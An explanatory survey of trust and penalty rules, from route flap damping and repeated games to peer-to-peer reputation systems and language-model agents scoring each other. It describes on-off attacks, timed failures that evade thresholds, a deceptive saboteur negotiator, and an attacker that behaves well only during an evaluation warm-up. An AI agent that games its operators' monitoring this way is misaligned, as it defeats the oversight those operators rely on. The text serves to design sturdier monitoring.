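Because penalties fade, a route can fail forever without being excluded if its failures are far enough apart. Let P be the penalty for each failure, H the half-life, S the threshold and T the time between failures. Between one failure and the next, the penalty shrinks by a factor x = 2^(−T/H). Just after a failure, the total is

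P + xP + x²P + …

which approaches P / (1 − x). The route stays in use if this limit is no higher than S, which requires x to be at most 1 − P/S. In terms of time, the failures must be at least

T = H × log₂(S / (S − P))

apart. Villamizar and colleagues had already noted one case, in which a route that fails once every half-life never passes a threshold worth two failures. The formula also agrees with Gray and colleagues, who expected Cisco routers to start damping when updates arrived about every 8 minutes. Only every second update in their tests was a withdrawal, and the formula gives 15 minutes between withdrawals, or 7.5 between updates.

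| Threshold | Shortest safe spacing | Failures allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15 minutes | 96 |
| 4000 | 6.2 minutes | 231 |
| 6000 | 3.9 minutes | 365 |
| 12,000 | 1.9 minutes | 765 |

So the change that spared nearly all the well-behaved routes also allowed a route eight times as many failures if they were evenly spaced. This was a good trade for routers, since cable faults aren't timed to stay below the threshold. A cheating agent might time its failures that way, as in the on-off attacks discussed later under peer-to-peer systems. An operator who wants to forgive bursts of noise without also allowing more spaced failures needs a second record that decays more slowly. Villamizar and colleagues suggested something like this, with one set of values for short, severe flapping and another, with a much longer half-life, for occasional failures over a long period. For example, if a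 penalty had a half-life of a week and a threshold of 50 failures, an outage that caused 20 errors in an hour would not trigger it, but an agent could stay below the threshold indefinitely only by failing no more than about five times a day.

Because the thresholds for excluding and readmitting a route differ, two equally reliable routes can end up in opposite states depending on their history. With Cisco's values, the penalty of an excluded route that keeps failing at even intervals drops below the readmission threshold of 750 only if the failures are more than 18.3 minutes apart (computed). Suppose a route fails every 17 minutes. If it starts with a clean record, its penalty peaks at about 1,840, below the exclusion threshold of 2,000, so the router never excludes it. But if a burst of echoes ever pushes the penalty above 2,000, the penalty then stays above about 840 and the route stays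 excluded for as long as the pattern lasts.

Raising only the suspension threshold widens this range. With that threshold at 12,000, a route that fails every five minutes stays in use unless a bad burst of failures has suspended it, in which case it stays suspended. If the failures are irregular, a long enough gap between them will eventually restore the route, but the wait could be long. An operator who raises the suspension threshold should therefore consider raising the restore threshold too.

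RFC 7196 also warns that an attacker can create false flaps to get a victim's addresses excluded, and says higher exclusion thresholds should make this slightly harder. Three quick flaps are enough to pass a threshold of 2000, while passing 12,000 takes thirteen. Once the victim is excluded, one false flap every 18 minutes keeps it out in either case, because the rate needed depends only on the restore threshold.

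### Recovery by time or by good conduct

The shop's refund agent stays at 49 points forever if it gets no refunds to issue. Under a rule like route flap damping, its penalty would fade while it waited, and it could issue refunds again within the hour. An agent that does nothing while suspended can't collect new penalties, so bad luck can't lock it out permanently. The idle decay in Microsoft's Rust code does the opposite, lowering an agent's trust while it waits.

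But the rule also restores trust to a dishonest agent that has done nothing to earn it. Suppose the shop uses Cisco's numbers and an agent commits two frauds each time its penalty falls to 750. The penalty rises to 2750 and takes 28 minutes to fall back, so the agent can commit about 100 frauds a day, slightly more than the 96 it could get away with by spacing them evenly. Under the shop's original rule, it would have to issue nine correct refunds to make up for each fraud.

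Forgiveness by time makes more sense for routes than for agents, because a router continues to receive announcements and withdrawals for a route it has excluded. If the route stays available for an hour without any, that is some evidence that the link is steady. Villamizar and colleagues made forgiveness depend more on such evidence by recommending that the penalty fade more slowly, or not at all, while the route is down. A suspended agent that does nothing for an hour provides no such evidence. The shop could get some by letting the agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve, and reducing its penalty only while it does so.

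The right response also depends on what caused the failures. A payment outage usually ends on its own, so a short suspension that expires automatically is reasonable. If the failures come from a fault in the agent's language model, the fault will still be there in an hour, so a short suspension won't fix it.

Clock-based recovery also penalizes busy agents more than equally careful slow ones, as Microsoft's calibration guide does. The shop can remove this bias by measuring the half-life in refunds instead of minutes. The penalty then fades with each refund, by the same forgetting factor used in evidence-based scores, but a suspended agent that issues no refunds is locked out again because its penalty never fades.

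Whichever way an agent recovers, the operator can set the suspension threshold according to how much harm a suspension would do. Villamizar and colleagues proposed suppressing a route more readily when the router knows another path to the same destination. Similarly, a shop with ten interchangeable refund agents can suspend one on weak evidence, but if it has only one, a false alarm stops all its refunds.

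## Repeated games with errors: when two agents score each other

Unlike a route suspended by a router, a suspended agent can retaliate. When two agents deal with each other, each may keep a trust score for the other. If one stops cooperating because it has given the other a low score, the other may record that as a failure, and a single mistake can lead to lasting mutual distrust.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders stock from a supplier's sales agent every day. The shop can pay in full or underpay, and the supplier can send good stock or poor stock. Game theorists study this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both sides cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other side does. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) explains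 that in a repeated game, players can decide whether to cooperate based on what their partner did before.

Once noise is added, an agent that means to cooperate has a 1% chance of defecting by accident each time, perhaps because a payment fails or a parcel breaks.

### Three answers to a defection

A grim-trigger player cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. As a trust rule, it withdraws trust permanently after one failure. If each player has a 1% chance of error per round, both get through a round without an error with probability 0.99², or 98.01%, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. Only 13% of pairs are still cooperating after 100 rounds. Once both players are defecting, each earns 1 point per round instead of 3, even though the first defection was a mistake.

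A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. This is like a trust score that depends only on the latest action, so one success restores the trust lost through one failure. Tit for tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but two such players handle errors badly. If the supplier defects by accident, the shop defects in the next round, while the supplier cooperates again. The supplier then copies that defection, and the two keep alternating between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round for each.

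A second error can turn the alternation into mutual defection. If only cooperative moves can go wrong, two tit-for-tat players never leave that state, which they reach after a calculated average of about 150 rounds. If 1% of intended defections also come out as cooperation, these errors can restore mutual cooperation. The pair then spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. A lower error rate delays this, but the long-run average is 2.25 for any rate above zero. The swings differ from those of a single AIMD score because each agent's response causes the other's next failure.

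Generous tit for tat adds a chance q of cooperating after a defection. Per Molander worked out in 1985 how generous a player can afford to be, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later arrived at the same formula. Two kinds of cheating limit q:

- A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner 3 points. The defection doesn't pay if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
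- A partner that always defects earns 5 when the generous player forgives it and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating if q is at most 1/2.

The probability of forgiving a defection, q, is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T, R, P and S are the payoffs in game theorists' usual notation. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, q is 1/3, which means forgiving one defection in three on average. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation of competing strategies, the strategy closest to this rule eventually displaced all the others.

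| Response | Average for two such players | A partner that always defects earns | A partner that defects every other round earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tit for tat | 1, or 2.25 if errors go both ways | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3 |

These are calculated long-run averages per round, and the last two columns ignore errors. With q at 1/3, an accidental defection leads to only two more defections on average before both players cooperate again.

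However, a partner can exploit generosity. A partner that defects every other round averages 3 points a round, the same as it would by always cooperating, while the generous player's average drops from 3 to 2.17. If the player forgave any more often, the partner would score higher by alternating than by cooperating. The safe level of forgiveness is lower if the relationship may end soon. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a player can safely forgive only about one defection in four.

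### When a refusal counts as a failure

Slow-up, fast-down rules can make mutual distrust spread faster. Suppose the two agents score each other with the shop's fixed steps, adding 1 for a success and subtracting 9 for a failure, and stop cooperating with a partner below 50. Three bad deliveries in a row take the supplier from 70 to 43, and the shop starts withholding payment. Even if the supplier had given the shop a perfect 100, six withheld payments bring that down to 46, and the supplier stops delivering good stock. Each has locked out the other, although the shop never made a mistake. If each failure had subtracted only 1 point, the supplier would have stopped only after 51 withheld payments, which might have given someone time to step in.

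One remedy is to stop recording justified retaliation as a failure. Under a variant called contrite tit for tat, an agent that has defected by accident accepts one round of retaliation and keeps cooperating, which ends the dispute. This works only if both sides agree on what happened. If the shop wrongly believes that a parcel arrived broken and withholds payment, the supplier sees no reason for it and retaliates.

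### Punishing when nobody has cheated

If agents never punished failures that might be accidents, a cheat could pass off its defections as accidents. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce or how strong demand is. A low price may mean that a rival secretly produced more or that demand fell.

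The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. A firm that cheats earns more at first but makes a price war more likely, and the firms set their output so that these two effects balance.

In this model, nobody ever cheats, and everyone knows it. The firms understand that a low price must come from weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. If they didn't, firms could oversell without risk and the cartel would collapse. Green and Porter contrast this with James Friedman's earlier model, in which firms see the agreed price clearly and never have to carry out their threat of permanent competition, because the threat itself deters cheating.

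In Green and Porter's worked example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms have about one price war a year and spend 20% of their time in one (computed), even though no firm has broken the agreement. Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

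Deterrence is therefore another reason to penalise failures, besides the harm they cause and the evidence they provide. It applies even when the operator learns nothing about the agent from a failure. But a penalty deters only agents or owners that would otherwise choose to cheat. If an agent fails because its language model misreads invoices, threatening to suspend it won't make it read them better. The argument also assumes that nobody can find out what caused the bad outcome. If a log that the agent couldn't have faked shows that an outage caused the failure, the operator can waive the penalty without encouraging cheating.

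A simplified version of the model gives the size of the penalty. Let G be what an agent gains by cheating for a while, and L what it loses in a suspension. If the operator suspends an honest agent with probability p and a cheating one with probability c, cheating doesn't pay as long as

(c − p)L ≥ G

The smallest sufficient penalty is G / (c − p). An honest agent is suspended with probability p, so its expected loss is G / (c/p − 1). For a given G, this loss depends only on c/p, which is how many times more often the rule suspends cheats than honest agents.

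Suppose an honest agent fails on 5% of its actions and a cheating one on 10%, and the operator checks every 20 actions. The table below gives the calculated results for three thresholds.

| Suspend after | Honest agent suspended | Cheating agent suspended | Penalty needed | Expected cost to honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures | 26% | 61% | 2.9 × G | 0.77 × G |
| 3 or more failures | 7.5% | 32% | 4.0 × G | 0.30 × G |
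| 4 or more failures | 1.6% | 13% | 8.5 × G | 0.14 × G |

Rare, heavy penalties deter the same cheating as frequent, light ones but harm honest agents less. The economist David Pearce made this point about cartels in a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). He explained that if more outcomes trigger a milder punishment, the rule is worse at separating good conduct from bad.

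The cost of a new identity limits how heavy the penalty can be. If a new identity costs a cheat 5 times G, it can escape the penalty of 8.5 times G by whitewashing, so the operator would have to use a lower threshold or make identities more expensive. Reducing the temptation also helps. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best when its members give up some profit in normal times, because it then needs fewer and shorter price wars. The shop could similarly limit the size of the refunds its agent may issue.

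### Judging a batch of outcomes

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed a rule that tolerates the expected number of failures and penalises only an excess. An employer, whom economists call the principal, can see whether each of an agent's tasks succeeded but not how hard the agent tried. The principal pays a constant wage for R tasks and then counts the successes. If an honest agent succeeds with probability a, the agent passes when its count is at least

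aR − B

where B is a margin for bad luck. An agent that passes starts a new batch. One that fails goes through a penalty phase of M periods, in which the principal pays on less favourable terms and the agent puts in less effort. It then starts a new batch with a clean record, so nobody is locked out.

Luck matters less in longer batches. Radner makes the margin, the number of failures allowed beyond those expected from an honest agent, grow faster than the square root of the batch size R but more slowly than R itself. As R grows, the chance that an honest agent fails the review shrinks towards zero, and so does the margin as a share of the batch. For example, if an honest agent fails on 5% of tasks and the principal allows 10 failures in a batch of 100 or 75 in a batch of 1,000, the margin rises from 5 failures to 25 but falls from 5% of the batch to 2.5%.

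| Batch | Failures allowed | Honest agent (5%) fails the review | Cheating agent (10%) passes the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| 1,000 tasks | 75 | less than 0.1% | less than 1% |

Radner proved that if both sides care enough about the future, suitable reviews bring them as close as they like to the best outcome they could reach with full information. The agent also needs protection from the principal, who might be tempted to cut its pay once it has earned enough successes to pass. In Radner's scheme, the agent responds to a pay cut by withdrawing its effort for a while.

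The rule is weakest near the end of a batch. An agent that has worked honestly through 950 of its 1,000 tasks will have failed about 48, so it can deliberately fail 27 of the last 50 and still pass. An agent that has already failed 76 times after 800 tasks can no longer pass, so it has no reason to be careful with the other 200. Radner suggested paying agents a share of the proceeds for successes above the quota, and making the penalty phase longer the further an agent falls short. He didn't know whether these changes would produce the best possible rule. An operator could also end batches at random, so that agents don't know when they can relax.

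Batches need to be long enough to average out luck but short enough for the agent to care about the review. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* describes an efficient review as one that pools results over on the order of 1 / (1 − δ) periods, where δ is the value an agent places on the next period relative to this one. For δ = 0.99, that suggests a batch of 100 periods, up to a constant factor.

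One appeal of batches is that the principal can keep the running score private, which makes it harder for an agent to know when it can get away with less effort. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that such private records improve only slightly on rules that everyone can follow as they go, provided that the signals distinguish well enough between different players' actions. In that case, the losses shrink at a similar rate under both kinds of rule as the players become more patient. An operator may therefore lose little by showing agents their scores.

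### Learning under a three-to-one rule

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built twenty simulated games in which software agents both cooperate and compete. Five of the games concern trust, and they use the 3-to-1 rule from *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*. The software compares each contribution with the partner's usual level and gives the difference a strength s between 0 and 1. If T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

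- after a contribution above the usual level, T becomes T + 0.10s(1 − T)
- after a contribution below it, T becomes T − 0.30sT

With s at its maximum, trust takes about 60 steps to climb from 0.2 to nearly 1, but only about 15 steps of defection to fall from 1 to nearly 0. By calculation, trust reaches 0.9 after 20 steps, so the last part of the climb is slow.

As with Microsoft's moving average, the asymmetry ratio rises with the trust score. It is 3 only at a score of 0.5 and reaches 27 at 0.9. If an agent fails on 10% of its steps and cooperates at full strength on the rest, its trust averages 0.75, the same as under an evidence-based score that counts each failure three times.

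In one of the games, RecoveryRace, two agents have 150 steps to rebuild trust to 0.9 after a breach. One full defection at a trust level of 0.85 lowers it to about 0.6, and the agent then needs ten steps of full cooperation to regain the lost trust (computed). The agents can therefore make several mistakes and still reach 0.9 in time, but not if they defect regularly.

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on the games. In the trust games, the best method, in which each agent learns separately, had an average return of about 65,000 points. The best method that pools information from all agents during training earned about 61,000. The estimated lead was 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 13.1%. Pant and Yu suggest that pooled training does worse because the agents' own actions keep changing how much they trust each other, but they didn't test this explanation separately.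 Tit for tat, which doesn't learn, earned about 45,000, beating nine of the fifteen trained methods in the published ranking.

This comparison doesn't show whether a 3-to-1 ratio is a good choice, because the ratio was the same throughout. The agents' rewards in these runs also included a share of their partners' earnings, so the agents had a reason to cooperate that rivals usually lack.

Pant and Yu also tested whether an agent could gain by turning on its partners late in a game, a situation much like the end of one of Radner's batches. In 504 tests across all twenty games, an agent switched abruptly from cooperation to defection at some point between halfway and the end, and it never gained at its partners' expense. When it instead reduced its cooperation gradually over the last fifth of the game, it profited in six of the twenty games, by at most 0.41%. Pant and Yu attribute these gains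 to penalties that miss small changes from one step to the next, as a rule that looks for sudden failures would.

### Language models with private scores

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, each covering five issues such as budget and location. Any deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. After each negotiation, the agents updated their private trust scores for the others and carried only these scores into the next one.

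The researchers compared beta scores with two other methods: one in which the model applied a fixed list of five measures, such as how often an agent's vote had blocked a deal, and one in which it used its own judgement. When two of the four honest negotiators were demanding and the other two were agreeable, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. The beta score was the most dependable of the three methods across the two models in the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

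Knowing who the saboteur was didn't help much by itself. The next table shows how often Grok agents reached a deal in games with one demanding and three agreeable negotiators. Without trust scores, they reached a deal in 45.5% of games.

| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions on using them | Instructions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
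| Fixed list | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own judgement | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

In the middle column, agents with instructions used scores that agents without instructions had formed. Most of the improvement appeared there, so it came from using the scores better rather than from forming better ones. The scores still had to be informative. Agents with the same instructions reached a deal in 55.5% of games when the scores were random and in 49% when every score was fixed at 0.5.

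The voting rule explains why agents didn't benefit from what they knew. The four honest agents could pass a deal without the saboteur, but only if all of them voted for it. Some expected the saboteur to vote no, wrongly concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted no themselves.

The benefit varied between models. Instructions made little difference to Gemini, although it often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, already reached a deal in more than 94% of games without trust scores, so they had little room to improve.

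Honest but stubborn agents risked looking like saboteurs. When Gemini used the fixed list, only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from low-trust agents were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. The list also counts a decisive "no" against the voter even when the saboteur made the proposal, so an honest agent can lose trust for a justified refusal, as in tit for tat.

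Even so, the negotiators didn't fall into a spiral of distrust. With beta scores, honest agents' trust in each other rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. But this was a mild test, because the beta score gives good and bad evidence equal weight and a low score never excluded anyone from the negotiations.

A gate would have been hard to set. The saboteur's beta score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to every agent's starting score of 0.5, because the others recorded little evidence against it. A gate at 0.4 would have let it stay, while a gate at 0.55 would have shut out every newcomer. Agents found the saboteur by comparing scores, but some agent will rank last even when every agent is honest.

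## Peer-to-peer reputation systems: agents that alternate good and bad conduct

The saboteur in those negotiations wanted every deal to fail, so its record was never very good. A more careful attacker does honest work most of the time and misbehaves only when its score is high enough that it will still be trusted afterward. Security researchers call this an on-off attack. They have studied it largely in peer-to-peer networks, where computers exchange data directly and each must decide which others to trust.

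Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, describe this attack in video streaming, where viewers' computers pass a video to each other in small chunks and a malicious computer can send corrupted ones. If a computer's trust score is the share of clean chunks it has sent, the malicious computer can corrupt every third chunk and keep its score above 0.5. The attack works because busy networks damage some chunks by accident, so any usable rule has to tolerate some failures.

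### Why averages and short windows fail

A plain average responds too slowly because, as with DynaTrust's scores, a long clean record protects an agent that turns bad. After 1,000 clean chunks, a computer can send 250 corrupted ones in a row before its average falls below a gate at 0.8. An average over only the last ten chunks recovers too quickly. Ten corrupted chunks in a row take the score to zero, but eight clean ones bring it back to 0.8.

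Forgetting factors are a compromise between the two, but *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) argues that they too fail against on-off attacks. With a single forgetting factor, the operator can't make the score fall faster without also making it recover faster.

An intermediate memory length helps a little. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* recalculated its negotiators' beta scores with four forgetting factors. The scores identified the saboteur 86.5% of the time with a factor of 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. But the saboteur had the same aim throughout, so this is a weak test of memory length against agents that alternate.

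### TrustGuard's three terms

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), designed a score specifically for agents that switch between good and bad conduct. They divided time into intervals and combined three quantities:

- R, the agent's average rating in the current interval
- H, a weighted average of its ratings in earlier intervals
- D, the difference R − H, which is negative when the agent's conduct has got worse

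The score is

αR + βH + γD

where γ has a small value, γ₁, when D is positive and a larger one, γ₂, when D is negative. In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, γ₁ was 0.05 and γ₂ was 0.2. The table gives the calculated scores for those settings.

| Agent's conduct | R | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First bad interval after a perfect history | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Always bad | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
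| First good interval after an entirely bad history | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first term alone would rise and fall with the agent's conduct, so an attacker would regain trust as soon as it behaved well again. The history term steadies the score and reduces the effect of accidents. The third term makes the score react to changes in conduct, more strongly to falls than to rises. Because D is R − H, this term shifts weight between the present and the past. With these settings, the current interval makes up 40% of the score when conduct has got worse and 25% when it has improved.

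Srivatsa and colleagues recommended making γ₂ larger than β, but in this experiment it was much smaller. Following their recommendation would have given agents with better histories lower scores after an entirely bad interval. If γ₂ were 0.9 and β 0.8, for example, an agent with a perfect history would score −0.1 after such an interval, and an agent with a worse history would score higher.

They also proposed calculating H pessimistically, by weighting each past interval by 1/R, which makes H the harmonic mean of the past ratings. If an agent has nine intervals at 1 and one at 0.1, its plain average is 0.91 but its harmonic mean is 0.53, so one bad interval lowers H sharply for as long as it stays in memory.

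A long record of conduct takes up storage, so TrustGuard compresses it. It keeps one summary number for the latest interval, one for the two before that, one for the four before those, and so on. Eight summaries cover 255 intervals, with the least detail about the oldest. In one test, an attacker switched between good and bad conduct every 100 intervals. With a ten-interval memory, it recovered from 100 bad intervals after only ten good ones. The compressed memory prevented this quick recovery. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could still erase its past in 256 intervals. By calculation, it would take longer, because each update passes on only part of one summary to the next. If an agent had always been bad, its oldest summary would rise only to about 0.6 after 256 good intervals.

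### What alternating costs the attacker

To compare rules, Srivatsa and colleagues measured the attacker's cost as the long-run average of its conduct minus its score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker adds to this cost while rebuilding its reputation, because it then behaves better than its score suggests, and reduces it while exploiting a good reputation, because it then behaves worse.

In the experiments, a simple average gave alternating attackers an average score close to their average conduct, whatever their timing. An agent that behaves well half the time gets an average score of about 0.5, which matches its average conduct. A symmetric forgetting factor only delays the score, so the two averages still match. To penalize alternating, a rule has to keep the agent's average score below its average conduct, which requires some asymmetry.

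In TrustGuard, the third term supplies it. If H is a plain average and α and β add up to 1, rises and falls in R relative to H balance over time, and the attacker's cost is

(γ₂ − γ₁) × m

where m is the average shortfall of R below H, counting intervals without a shortfall as zero. For an attacker that alternates between ten good and ten bad intervals, a ten-interval memory gives an m of 0.275 and a cost of about 0.04. That is a mild penalty. Honest agents also lose something, because their ratings vary by chance. An agent that performs 20 actions per interval and fails on 5% of them would lose about 0.003.

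In the experiments, a longer memory raised the cost. When the attacker switched every ten intervals, memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals gave costs in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. With a memory of 15, the record always includes part of the last bad spell, so the attacker can never start the next one with a clean history. The size of the jump from 1 to 3.02 probably depends on details of the simulation, since a plain-average history would add only about 9% (computed).

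Srivatsa and colleagues expected an attacker that knew the length of the memory to switch between good and bad conduct at intervals of that length. They also tried three less regular patterns. The attacker's cost was 2.28 times that of regular switching when it switched at random times, 2.08 times when it chose random levels of good conduct, and 1.36 times when it changed gradually.

An attacker can also exploit delays in the evidence. In TrustGuard, two computers exchange signed proofs that they dealt with each other, and a trusted server settles disputes if one side withholds its proof. If that server is offline for long periods, an attacker can cheat without losing any trust until the server returns. Its score then falls steeply, but the attacker has already benefited from cheating.

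### Letting good conduct fade faster

An operator can also create an asymmetry by forgetting bad conduct more slowly than good conduct. Suppose the operator multiplies good evidence by 0.8 after each action and bad evidence by 0.95. A failure initially counts the same as a success, but it stays in the record about four times as long. In the long run, this has nearly the same effect as a penalty weight of 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 in a beta score.

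*Secure IoT Routing* (Jiang and Liu, 2022) tested this in simulated networks of small wireless sensors that use a routing protocol called RPL. Sensors pass each other's packets towards a central node, which keeps a trust score for each sensor. A malicious sensor can drop packets, and can target one neighbour's packets to make that neighbour look unreliable. The simulation had 15 nodes, three of them malicious, and ran for 150 minutes.

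Jiang and Liu multiplied old evidence by e^(−λ) at each action, so a higher λ means faster forgetting. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means the scores separate malicious from honest sensors perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When good and bad evidence faded equally fast, the best of four rates was 0.3, with an accuracy of 0.630. Keeping all the evidence or only the latest action gave lower accuracy.

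The best asymmetric setting had a rate of 0.2 for good conduct and zero for bad, and its accuracy was 0.758. The best accuracy was about 0.754 with a gap of 0.3 between the two rates, about 0.74 with a gap of 0.4, and about 0.67 with a gap of 0.1. Of all the asymmetric settings, 79% beat the best symmetric one, which is better evidence for asymmetry than the result for any single pair of rates.

The best setting would be dangerous in a network that ran for longer, because a rate of zero means failures never fade, while successes fade so quickly that they never add up to more than about 5.5. By calculation, an honest sensor that loses 1% of its packets would score about 0.37 after 1,000 packets and 0.06 after 10,000, so any fixed trust threshold would eventually lock it out. The simulation could easily have been too short to show this, since each sensor sent only one packet of its own per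 minute.

Jiang and Liu included a way to clear suspected sensors. When a sensor's score falls below the gate, the central node can tell it to send its packets through a different neighbour. If the score then recovers, the central node attributes the fault to the old neighbour instead. The shop could similarly move a suspected refund agent to another payment service before suspending it.

### What the "resistance" proofs show

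Kang and Wu wanted a mathematical guarantee against on-off attacks. If g is the number of clean chunks a computer has sent and b the number of corrupted ones, their score is

e^(−ρb) × g / (g + η)

In their simulations, η was 1 and ρ was ln 2, so each corrupted chunk halved the score. They called a rule resistant if a run of bad acts always lowers the score by more than an equally long run of good acts would raise it, and offered a proof that their rule is resistant whenever ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η).

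Ye, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust-Centric Privacy-Preserving Blockchain for Dynamic Spectrum Management in IoT Networks*, used a similar argument for devices that report which radio frequencies are free. Their basic score is

e^(−ρb) × (1 − e^(−ηg))

They showed that it changes faster with b than with g if ρ is large enough.

Kang and Wu's condition isn't always sufficient. It holds when η is 10 and ρ is 0.1, but for a computer that has sent one clean chunk and no corrupted ones, another clean chunk raises the score about nine times as much as a corrupted one would lower it. The settings in their simulations don't have this problem. Ye and colleagues compared rates of change instead of the effects of whole acts, which leaves a similar gap when η is small.

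Even a sound proof of this kind wouldn't rule out an on-off attack. The shop's refund rule easily passes the same test, because a failure lowers trust nine times as much as a success raises it, yet an agent that cheats on every tenth refund ends each cycle of ten with the trust it started with. The test compares equal numbers of good and bad acts, but an attacker can choose any ratio. Resistance therefore determines how many good acts are needed to offset each bad one, and an attacker that keeps performing enough good acts can cheat indefinitely.

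Kang and Wu's formula limits the number of bad acts if bad evidence never fades, but the limit applies to honest computers too. With the settings in their simulations, one corrupted chunk would then keep a sender's score below 0.5, no matter how many clean chunks followed. Because congestion can damage an honest sender's chunks, Kang and Wu let bad evidence fade, although more slowly than good evidence. An attacker can therefore wait for its bad record to fade and attack again.

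Ye and colleagues thought the earlier rule punished honest mistakes too harshly. In their version, a wrong report loses weight steadily and stops counting after P rounds. With η = 2, ρ = 0.35, P = 100 and a gate of 0.6, the rule meets their condition for resistance, but a device with a long record can lie once every 55 rounds forever without its score falling below 0.6 (computed).

Attackers can also work as a group and take turns behaving badly. Kang and Wu simulated ten computers that took turns sending corrupted chunks, so each corrupted only one chunk in ten. The computers' scores fell more slowly than those in a group of five, where each had to corrupt one chunk in five. A rule that tolerates a seemingly small share of bad acts from each agent can therefore let a large group attack continuously.

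The tests in these papers mostly used attackers that cheat often. Kang and Wu's attackers corrupted between 10% and 50% of their chunks over 50 exchanges, and Ye and colleagues' attackers misbehaved in every third round. Salimitari and colleagues tested two or three honest periods for each dishonest one and dismissed an attacker that behaves honestly most of the time as "not realistic". But an attacker that knows the rule has good reason to behave honestly most of the time, because this keeps its score above the gate.

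### When good conduct is cheap

How easily an attacker can offset a bad act also depends on how much money or effort the good acts require. If the shop counts every refund equally, its agent can offset one $2,000 fraud with nine correct refunds of $5.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, studied this problem in networks of vehicles that warn each other about hazards. A malicious vehicle can report potholes correctly to build trust, then lie about an accident near a school. Her system gives larger rewards and penalties for reports about more serious events and more critical places. It combines an event's severity s and its location's importance c, both between 0 and 1, as s + c − sc.

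With up to a quarter of vehicles malicious, the new system wrongly flagged 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack, while Beta scores wrongly flagged 7.8% to 49.7%. But the new system was slower to detect attackers, and it was weaker against on-off attacks when there were more attackers. When attackers also lied about other vehicles, every method failed once about a third of the vehicles were malicious.

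If the shop weighted each refund by its value, it would again mix the cost of a failure into the score. A separate score for large refunds would avoid that and still stop the agent from using small refunds to earn permission for large ones.

### Attackers that know the rule

Researchers don't always test newer designs against an attacker that adapts to them. Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things*, adjust the length of the memory so it holds enough ratings even when a device is rarely active. They also divide the score by a factor that grows with the number of poor ratings in memory. At one possible setting, one poor rating halves the score and two cut it to a third. They report detecting on-off attackers about 44% more accurately than earlier methods.

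But their attackers switched between good and bad service on a preset schedule. An attacker that knew the rule could wait until its last poor rating had dropped out of memory before giving poor service again, so it would never have more than one poor rating counting against it.

Jiang and Liu's attackers were somewhat more adaptive. They watched how many packets their neighbours dropped and kept their own record slightly better than average, which helps against an operator that looks for the worst performers. But they didn't adjust to the rates at which evidence faded.

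*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested an attacker that exploited the trust rule itself. Language-model agents learned how far to trust each other from a set of warm-up questions, and their trust scores then stayed fixed. The attacker knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly. It later succeeded in 61% to 95% of its attacks, depending on the language model, well above its success rate when the agents had no trust scores. A trust rule can therefore do more harm than good if an attacker knows when the evaluation ends.

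Updating the scores occasionally after the warm-up restored much of the protection. The updates would also need to come at unpredictable times, or the attacker could behave well only when they were due.

### When strict filtering makes results worse

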